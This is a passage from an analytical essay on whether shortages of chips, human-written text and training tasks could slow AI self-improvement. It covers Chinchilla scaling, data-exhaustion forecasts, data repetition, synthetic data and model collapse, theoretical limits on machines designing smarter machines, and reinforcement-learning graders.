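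If the experiments do have to grow, the supply of chips limits how fast the loop can go. That supply has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 per year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so AI could still improve quickly. But the extra chips would relieve the shortage only if the labs didn't use them all for bigger training runs, because then every frontier-sized experiment would need more compute again.

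## The supply of human-written data

More chips would ease a shortage of experiments, but using them for larger training runs also requires more text. The supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than labs' supply of chips.

### How the need for data grows with compute

The usual estimate of this need comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their aim was to find the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is roughly

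C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the number of arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, so each should grow with the square root of compute. Earlier advice had put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data.

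To test their result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became known as the Chinchilla rule.

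By their estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216.2 trillion. The larger model therefore needs about ten times as much text and a hundred times as much compute. Under the earlier advice, about three and a half times as much text would have been enough for a hundredfold increase in compute.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3 per cent. Under the Chinchilla rule, fourfold growth in compute doubles the need for text each year.

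The best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from 20. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), several groups have confirmed that model size and data should grow together, but fewer tokens per parameter are best when the data is of higher quality. Many developers deliberately use far more than 20. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this "overtraining" produces a small model that is cheap to run, and it further increases the demand for text.

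### The forecasts and how they have fared

The best-known forecast of a shortage comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text exists and projected how fast training datasets would grow, to find the year in which the datasets would be as large as the supply of text.

The first version, from October 2022, made separate estimates for good text and for text of all kinds. The estimate for good text was based on the sources in existing training datasets, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, and on how far each source could grow. It came to 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion, and the paper projected that developers would use them up before 2026. For text of all kinds, the range was about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, which developers would use up between 2030 and 2050. According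 to the paper, a rich company such as Google could probably obtain about 100 trillion words, but reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, phone calls and video meetings.

A revised version from 2024 uses a single "effective" stock of about 400 trillion tokens of public text, adjusted for quality and repeated use. It averages two projections of demand, one that extends the past growth of datasets and one that applies the Chinchilla rule to expected compute. A single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring this forward by about a year.

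The numbers in the 2022 forecast for good text proved roughly right, but AI progress did not stall. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the size of their training corpus as more than 32 trillion tokens. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 24 trillion words, more than the highest 2022 estimate of the total supply of good text. The boundary between good and ordinary text turned out to be movable, a possibility Villalobos and colleagues had listed among the ways their forecast could fail.

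Although it is too early to judge the 2024 forecast by its dates, the growth it implies can already be checked. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. To reach 400 trillion by 2028, the largest datasets would have to grow about 2.3-fold each year from that size, reaching nearly 80 trillion tokens in 2026.

Open models, whose developers publish their weights and often the size of their datasets, are well below this path. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) about 12 trillion, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) 8.2 trillion, some of it synthetic. Figures collected in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) add up to about 11 trillion for SmolLM3 and about 6 trillion for Olmo 3 7B, both from 2025. The counts are not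 exactly comparable because each developer divides text into tokens differently. Motif's 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion with several other tokenizers. Still, the largest of these datasets is about twice the size of Llama 3's after two years, whereas the forecast implied a fivefold increase.

This may reflect a shortage of chips among open developers more than a change in the need for data. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate five times as high for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. DeepSeek used nearly six times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends for that amount of compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from models that use all their parameters for every token.

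The companies with the most compute don't publish the size of their datasets. If one of them had started at GPT-4's level, increased its pretraining compute fourfold a year for three years and followed the Chinchilla rule, it would now need about 100 trillion tokens. It may have found that many, repeated the data it had, or put the extra compute into reinforcement learning instead. So the forecast is failing for the models that outsiders can check, which don't include the most important ones.

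### Repeating the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Each pass through the data is called an epoch. Earlier work had advised against repetition, but in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as fresh data. Further repetition helps less, and they extended the Chinchilla equations to account for this.

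Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size trained only on fresh text, to find how much fresh text would have produced the same improvement. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

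If a dataset is used for five epochs and each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, the dataset is worth about three times its size. If the need for text doubles each year, that adds a little over a year and a half of supply. The 2028 forecast already includes this time, because the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens allows for repetition.

When the amount of text is fixed, more compute eventually stops helping. With 500 million different tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that the best result comes from a model with 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs, and that a larger model or more epochs would make the loss worse. The best number of epochs also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Frontier models are much larger than any of these, so the exact numbers are not reliable at that scale. But the results suggest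 that a lab with abundant chips and a fixed supply of text would reach a limit if it kept training in the usual way.

### Spending compute to save data

Kim and colleagues at Stanford changed the training method. They simulated a future with unlimited compute and scarce text by limiting themselves to 200 million tokens. With standard methods, large models and many passes through the data led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text.

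The researchers made two fairly simple changes. They increased weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and the loss then kept falling as the models grew. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised that figure to 5.17. The standard method in this comparison already repeated its data as often as was useful, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

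However, they require much more compute. The five models have 7 billion parameters in total, while the Chinchilla rule would recommend about 10 million for so little text. Since each model was also trained on the text many times, the training took thousands of times as much compute as the rule recommends. A 3.75-fold saving in text covers about two years of growing demand, while a thousandfold increase in compute takes five years at the current rate of growth. Part of the gain requires less compute, since a single model with strong weight decay achieved a 2.09-fold saving. Kim and colleagues also trained one small model on the output of an eight-model ensemble and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit, but this mainly saves compute when the model is in use, because a lab would still have to train the ensemble first.

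Nobody has shown that the data savings hold at the scale of frontier models. The largest dataset Kim and colleagues tested had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 the size of DeepSeek's. Their trend lines predict roughly the same saving at every scale. Even if that is right, a constant saving would postpone the shortage only once. Avoiding a shortage indefinitely while compute grows fourfold a year would require data efficiency to nearly double every year.

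Kim and colleagues' most impressive figure comes from mathematics. They took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained with the default settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of the gain came from correcting poor settings, because processing the text in smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The run on 73 billion tokens didn't get the same correction, so the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Still, it shows that careless training can waste a lot of data, and AI systems could plausibly find better settings.

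### Filtering, other media and private text

Better filtering gets more out of text that developers already have. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model from China, describes training a classifier (a program that sorts documents) to find useful knowledge in web pages that ordinary quality filters rate as mediocre. The developers also collected newer copies of public code repositories and more web pages containing code, which gave them 28 per cent more unique code tokens. Solar Open 2's developers trained on 10 trillion tokens, then filtered the same corpus much more strictly and trained on what was left for another 1 trillion tokens.

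Filtering has probably delayed the shortage more than the 2022 forecast assumed, but there is less evidence that it can keep doing so. Villalobos and colleagues found modest gains from several ways of selecting data. One method of removing poor documents helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another selection method helped about as much as adding 20 per cent more data. Automatically generated and templated web pages are also a growing problem. DeepSeek removes them because training on them can damage a model, so not every new page adds to the supply.

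Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images and videos were too few to prevent a data bottleneck. Scientific instruments produce far more data. One forecast put genome data alone at 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from it that is useful for other tasks. Code is more clearly useful, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing it into the training data let developers scale up by a further factor of two. However, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code and mathematical text among the scarcest kinds of data, which matters for self-improvement because AI research uses both.

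Private text is the largest unused source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. Adding the highest estimate for the public web brings the total to 3 quadrillion. But tripling the stock would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. No developer is likely to get all of this text, because competing companies own it, and using people's private messages would be a grave violation of their privacy and would probably bring lawsuits. Much of the text is also of low quality.

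A lab could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That cost rules out buying text on the scale of the internet, but labs can still buy small amounts of expert work, such as worked solutions in a field with little public text. In recent years labs have bought reinforcement learning environments as well as text.

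Villalobos and colleagues estimated when the text would run out, but they did not predict that AI would then stop improving. They thought developers would probably overcome the shortage, with synthetic data among the most promising methods.

### What algorithmic progress consists of

Whether a data shortage would stop self-improving AI depends partly on why algorithms have become more efficient. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data, and Beren Millidge (2025) argues that these gains account for much of the apparent progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite him among those who think a lack of good data could hold back AI capabilities. For the opposing view, they cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from each token.

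The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their models shows why this matters. With the letters slightly changed, it is

loss = E + a/N^m + b/D^n

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data, D, grows. If D is fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + b/D^n, however large the model becomes. Data-augmenting progress multiplies D by a factor that rises over time, so the third term keeps shrinking even if people write nothing new.

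Suppose AI systems take over AI research and get no new human text. If Ho and colleagues are right about the past and the pattern continues, these systems can keep finding ways to get more out of the existing text, and the fixed supply need not slow the feedback loop. But if their discoveries only have the same effect as extra chips, they will need more text. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues project requires efficiency to rise more than 300-fold, which by the square-root rule would call for about 17 times as much text. Starting from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the lab would need about 570 trillion in less than a year and a half, which is more than the whole effective stock of public text.

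On Millidge's view, some of the progress usually credited to algorithms came from people who wrote, collected and selected better text. An AI that only redesigned the training method could not repeat those gains, so the historical record would overstate what AI researchers could do with fixed data. The loop would slow down until someone supplied more data.

But data can improve without new human data. Language models labelled some of the examples that the GLM-5 developers used to train their classifier, so AI is already helping to improve the data for later models. If most past gains came from selecting and cleaning text, Millidge could be right about the history and AI could still continue the trend for a while. If they came from people writing things that no earlier dataset contained, the bottleneck would be much harder to avoid. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the data work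 requires people, which neither side's main claim establishes.

There is little good evidence to settle the question. Villalobos and colleagues, who include Ho, write that they do not know the precise share of efficiency gains that comes from doing more with less data. They think data efficiency may be improving fast enough to make up for the stock of human-written data running out, which is a much weaker claim than that data will not be a bottleneck. A lab could learn more by training one model with old methods on new data and another with new methods on old data, then comparing both with a model trained with old methods on old data.

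Even an AI that used its training text with perfect efficiency could learn only what people had put into it. For this reason, Understanding AI expects AI to level off near human performance on many tasks even if there turns out to be no shortage of tokens. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), is more optimistic. It suggests that AI systems may get past a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by acting in simulations and in the real world and training on the results.

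## Training on text that models write themselves

The cheapest way to get new text is to have a language model write it, which produces one kind of synthetic data. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a lab would match the whole effective stock of public text in 40 days. But it is unclear whether a new model can learn anything from this text that the model that wrote it didn't already know.

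### What a model's own text can contain

A model produces text from its weights, its prompt and some random numbers. The text therefore can't contain any information about the world that the weights and the prompt lacked. The formal version of this objection is a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Z depends only on Y and on chance, then for any X

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to a model that trains on its own output. Let X be the capability that the model is trying to acquire and P₁, P₂ and so on its weights after each round. The text in each round depends only on the current weights and chance, and the next weights depend only on the current weights and that text. So P₂ can contain no more information about X than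 P₁ did, and the same holds for every later round. The result covers any training method as long as nothing enters from outside. New data or a check against the correct answers would break this assumption.

Imitation also gives a model no direction in which to improve. A model that learned to predict its predecessor's text perfectly would be a copy of that predecessor, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

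The reply is that the theorem ignores the computation needed to work out an answer. For example, the rules of arithmetic fully determine that 487 × 362 is 176,294, so in the theorem's terms the answer adds no information. Yet a model that knows the rules may still get such problems wrong. If 30 per cent of its attempts are right, a successor trained to imitate all of them would also be right about 30 per cent of the time. But suppose the model attempts each of 10,000 problems ten times, and a short program discards the wrong attempts. If the attempts are independent, about 9,700 of the problems will have at least one correct solution. A successor trained on the remaining attempts can do much better than 30 per cent.

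Strictly speaking, the checking program is an outside source of information, but a model that knows the rules could have written it, and then the program adds only computation. The model could even replace the program with a vote among its own attempts. If no two wrong answers coincide, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens for 85 per cent of the problems. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, such as forgetting to carry, the wrong answer wins and the next model learns the mistake more firmly. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar failure in a loop that used a model as the judge. The judge's critiques looked plausible in every round, while the quality of the output fell and nothing inside the loop revealed it.

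Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this reply into a general theory. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules of Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play from the rules alone. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because a short description of the rules and the training algorithm determines the result. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, but they warn that a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

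Zenil and colleagues would say that computation makes existing information accessible, while Finzi and colleagues say that it creates information. They disagree mostly about words. Zenil and colleagues argue that a self-improving system needs some external test of its proposals, such as a proof checker, a running program or an experiment. Despite their paper's title, they don't argue that self-improvement is impossible. By their account, frontier AI systems such as Fable and Astra already go beyond pure text prediction by using roughly this kind of external test, though they remain limited.

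A model can't work out by computation alone who won an election held after its training ended. But much of what an AI researcher needs to know is closer to the multiplication problem. How well a new training method works depends on the code, the data and the chips, so a lab can find out by running it. The information argument is therefore weaker for AI research than for most other subjects, although the runs may be expensive.

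### Alexander's theorem on knowing agents

A theorem from mathematical logic seems to show that, under certain assumptions, a machine can't design even one machine more intelligent than itself (Alexander, 2019, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*).

His agents are highly idealized. Each agent is a set of statements it knows, all of which are true and which a computer program could list. The agent also knows everything that logically follows from these statements. It has unlimited time and observes nothing.

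Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². Short programs can describe many ordinals, and describing larger ones takes increasingly inventive generalisation. On this measure, an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose description the agent recognises.

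Suppose that agent A knows agent B's code and also knows that B believes only truths. The proof then takes three steps:

1. From the code, A can work out a program that lists every ordinal description B recognises.
2. Because B is truthful, A knows that everything on the list really does describe an ordinal.
3. A can therefore describe the smallest ordinal above all of them, which is more than B can do, so A is more intelligent than B.

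A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it designs and has made sure that the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. If so, each machine is less intelligent than its designer, as measured by ordinals. A chain of machines that each design the next must also end, because a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. The chain must end even if ordinals are a poor measure of intelligence.

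Real AI development doesn't meet these conditions. A lab has its model's weights but no proof that the model believes only truths. The measure also doesn't account for speed, so a machine that does in an hour what would take its designer a million years could still rank lower. Alexander himself points out that two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep their half secret, so neither would know the whole.

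More importantly, a machine can escape the theorem's limit by getting new information from outside. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that a certain very large number is an ordinal because a trusted mathematics professor said so. A new machine could learn this after its creation and overtake its designer. Alexander answers that the new machine will have made only finitely many observations at any time, so someone could tell the designer what they were. That would put the designer ahead again, but only because it had received the outside information too. An older model that nobody updates stays behind. So the theorem limits a chain of perfect reasoners that receive no outside information, and a lab that collects new data has no such chain. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

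### How model collapse happens

Real models don't make the perfect copies used in these arguments, and their errors can build up when each generation trains on the previous one's output. The best-known account of this effect, called model collapse, is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

The main cause is that every sample is finite. Suppose a fact makes up one in a million of the items a model produces, and the next model trains on a million of them. There is about a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't include the fact. The next model may then never produce it, and if so, no later generation can learn it. The rare facts that survive face the same risk in the next round. Further errors arise if the network is too simple to represent the data or if the training method has biases of its own.

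Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data.

Early collapse is easy to miss. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random items differ. In a simple model of repeated sampling with N items per generation, they calculate that diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N each generation, so with 1,000 items it would take about 700 generations to halve. But this measure depends mainly on common items, so it barely changes while rare ones disappear. That could matter for research, which often relies on knowledge that only a few documents contain.

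Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model then wrote a continuation for every block of 64 tokens, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

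### What prevents it

The best-known model collapse result came from discarding the original data, which no lab has a reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of very simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new dataset of the same size. The loss rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to them. Dataset growth alone doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

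A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² of that amount, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first generation.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories in this experiment, so the fixed starting data that kept the models stable didn't have to be human text. For images, however, the error still rose slowly as data accumulated.

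Researchers have since disagreed about whether accumulation is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, so every round may need fresh real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can stay accurate even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

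Some of this disagreement arises because researchers define "model collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising.

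Zenil and colleagues show that the share of real data in any one round doesn't determine whether a model's error disappears over time. In their simplest model, each new generation is a weighted average of the old model and a fixed outside source. If the source's weight is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial error shrinks to a tenth after nine rounds and continues toward zero. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size. The weights approach zero in both cases, but the error disappears only in the first because the sum of those weights grows without limit.

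*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis to networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source of data. A model can train entirely on synthetic text and remain stable if the model that wrote the text has such a source. In this theoretical analysis, where the information originally comes from matters more than how much of the training text is synthetic.

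Labs can meet this condition by keeping their old datasets, so collapse is a poor reason to expect a long delay. Schaeffer and colleagues reach a similar view of the catastrophic scenarios, but they take the loss of rare data seriously. Self-improvement also requires much more than avoiding collapse, because the generated text must make the next model better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to a finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

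### Generated text in pretraining

Some theoretical work suggests that even a little synthetic text does harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that synthetic text can stop a model from improving with more data even when it makes up only 0.1 per cent of the training set. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims by training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. For the first, a model rewrote web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote textbook chapters from keywords or outlines taken from the web.

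| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 per cent. For model-written textbooks, it was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale. These results are evidence against the idea that any synthetic text harms a model. Kang and colleagues note that the pessimistic theory rests on highly simplified models. But they trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so they didn't test whether the gains last when the process is repeated.

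If the need for text doubles each year, as the Chinchilla rule implies, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times would cover about two to three years of growth. A frontier lab would probably gain less, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web pages. They describe one style of rewriting as similar to aggressive filtering, and labs already filter their data, so they may have had part of this gain. The advantage of synthetic text also looked smaller for larger models than for larger datasets.

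The experiment also differs from self-improvement because the model that wrote the text had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model that learned from it. The smaller models could pick up things that the larger one had learned elsewhere. A lab at the frontier has no larger model to learn from.

Kang and colleagues had models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion model's text was better training material than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's text was no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse. If more capable models don't write better training text, the gain from this method doesn't grow from one generation to the next. The test was small, though. The models trained on the text had 1 billion parameters each and were trained on 5 billion tokens. The researchers also judged the text by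 these models' loss, which may miss gains in reasoning.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) is closer to a frontier lab's situation because its method doesn't rely on copying a stronger model. The best results again came from mixing real and synthetic documents. Adding more synthetic documents kept improving prediction of ordinary text, but scores on most question-answering tests peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens. Synthetic documents seem to help models learn more from a fixed collection of real ones. The paper suggests that this is because repeating the real documents brings diminishing returns.

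### Better answers and data from users

Genewein and colleagues call the shortage of suitable training data the "data wall". They agree that naively training a model on its own output can make it worse. Their main solution is to use more computation on each answer. A model that reasons at length or searches through many attempts can write something better than its first attempt. The next model learns to produce answers of that quality directly, so its own search starts from better first attempts. AlphaZero improved at board games in this way.

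This is the multiplication example on a much larger scale, and it requires a signal that shows which answers are better. In mathematics and programming, a program can often provide one. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of such a signal for general intelligence as a separate bottleneck, which could make self-improvement stall or degenerate.

Users of AI systems are another source of training data. Millions or billions of people bring their own problems, and companies already pay for the computation to answer them. Genewein and colleagues think the improved answers could provide a great deal of data just beyond what the underlying model can do unaided. More generally, they call self-improvement "memetic" when AI systems produce proofs, software tools or notes that save later systems effort, as human culture does for people, and "genetic" when the design of the system itself changes. They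 think memetic self-improvement may already be happening.

The information argument also doesn't apply to conversations with users, because users know things that the model doesn't. For example, an engineer who reports that a repaired pump still leaks supplies a new fact. Shumailov and colleagues likewise expected data about genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable as generated text filled the web.

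But user data grows with the number of users and the time they spend, and a lab can't speed this up by adding chips. Many conversations end without any sign of whether the advice worked. Users also can't reliably judge answers they don't understand, which will become a bigger problem if models surpass human experts. User data is therefore likely to help most with practical knowledge and least with research that few people can assess.

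Genewein and colleagues think that data may slow progress rather than fundamentally block it, if labs can scale up data generation and collection along with compute.

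## Making training tasks: environments, graders and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every attempt the model makes, which provides a signal that the model's own text lacks. But it needs problems that are hard enough to teach the model something and easy enough for it to solve occasionally. Labs now spend heavily on such problems. Ray Solomonoff was working on how to design them in the 1950s.

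### Solomonoff's training sequences

According to the biographical article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his early paper "An Inductive Inference Machine" already relied on training sequences, in which the machine reuses its answers to easy problems when it meets harder ones. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, describes a later version of the machine. It receives pairs of inputs and outputs and searches for a program that turns one into the other. It gives each candidate program a probability, based on the code in its earlier solutions, and tries quick and probable candidates first. The search takes at most about

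T / P

where T is the time needed to test the solution and P is the probability that the machine gave it beforehand. Solomonoff calls this the conceptual jump size. In his example, a test takes a millionth of a second and P is 10⁻¹⁶, so the search takes 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine makes better use of its past solutions and P rises to 10⁻⁸, the search takes 100 seconds.

The order of the problems matters because P depends on what the machine has already solved. Suppose that a solution has two parts and that an untrained machine gives each a probability of 10⁻⁸. Finding both at once would take 300 years. But if the trainer first sets two easier problems, one for each part, the machine solves each in 100 seconds. Suppose it then gives each part a probability of 1/100 as a building block. The combination has a probability of 1/10,000, and the machine finds it in a hundredth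 of a second. The three problems together take less than four minutes.

More compute is a poor substitute for missing easy problems. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can find solutions that are a thousand times less probable, meaning programs with about ten more yes-or-no choices. In the example, it would still need about four months to solve the hard problem without the easy ones.

Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, tested the idea on a small scale. His program solved six simple problems in 245 seconds when it updated its probabilities after each solution, and in 7,150 seconds when it did not. On one problem, raising a number to the fourth power, it reused code for squaring and was 272 times faster. These results show that the mechanism works on easy problems, but not how well it would work on harder ones.

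A trainer also has to write the sequence of problems. Solomonoff describes a top-down method, in which the trainer takes a hard problem with a known solution, breaks the solution into simpler functions, and writes a problem for each function. This works only for problems that someone has already solved, which is a serious limitation if the machine is meant to surpass its teachers. The trainer can also work upwards from easy problems, but then has to guess which ones will be useful later. At first the trainer can calculate the size of every jump. Once the machine becomes too complicated for that, the trainer has to infer what it has learned by seeing which problems it solves easily, as a teacher does with a pupil.

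In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff called the training sequence "perhaps the most critical component" of his system in 2002. A year later he thought updating the probabilities was harder, because faster computers could manage larger jumps in the sequence. He also wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as much as 20 years. Yet in a paper that cites work from 2009, he reported that his training sequences still dealt mainly with elementary algebra. Writing them by hand was clearly slow, but one researcher's pace is weak evidence of what a large industry could do.

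### Whether learning has a speed limit

If every skill builds on earlier ones, learning may take a minimum number of steps, no matter how clever the learner is. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, concludes from this that training an AI system will always be slow.

The essay starts from Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. Three frames probably don't contain enough information for that. Even if they did, the essay argues, the superintelligence would still have to work out the answer, just as someone who knows the distances between many cities still has to find the shortest route through them, which can take a long time. A learner can skip a step only if it already has knowledge, including built-in assumptions, that makes the step unnecessary.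 So there must be a minimum time for a learner to get from knowing nothing to knowing a lot.

This minimum probably exists, but the essay gives no estimate of it, and its author concedes that the number of steps may be quite small. Without an estimate, we can't tell from the argument whether the delay would last an hour or a century. A fixed number of steps also takes less time on faster chips.

Many of the steps can happen in parallel. Suppose a system needs 1,000 skills, arranged in 20 levels of 50, and each skill depends only on skills from lower levels. A single learner that acquires one skill per round needs 1,000 rounds, while fifty learners that share what they know after each round need only 20. The sharing is the difficult part. Solomonoff made a similar proposal, to merge machines that had learned from different training sequences, but he warned that simple merging would not combine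 the functions that different machines had found into new ones.

The essay's argument is also about a learner that starts with almost nothing, whereas a lab building its next model already has the previous model, its training data and its tasks. The author makes much the same point when comparing AI with evolution, noting that people can copy a digital system and improve it directly. The self-improvement loop has to get through the longest chain of new skills that depend on one another. That could still take years if each skill requires a training task that nobody has written.

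### What one graded task can teach

In a modern lab, the learner is a language model instead of a program search, but the chance of finding a solution matters just as much. In an example from software engineering, the model gets a program that fails one of its tests, tools for reading, editing and running the code, and a prompt asking for a repair. It makes 64 separate attempts. After each one, the grader runs the tests and scores the attempt 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't.

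Suppose 16 attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. In a simple version of the method, the training program adjusts the weights in proportion to these differences, making the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Because the score doesn't show which tokens mattered, a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive idea. The program can separate the two only by comparing many attempts.

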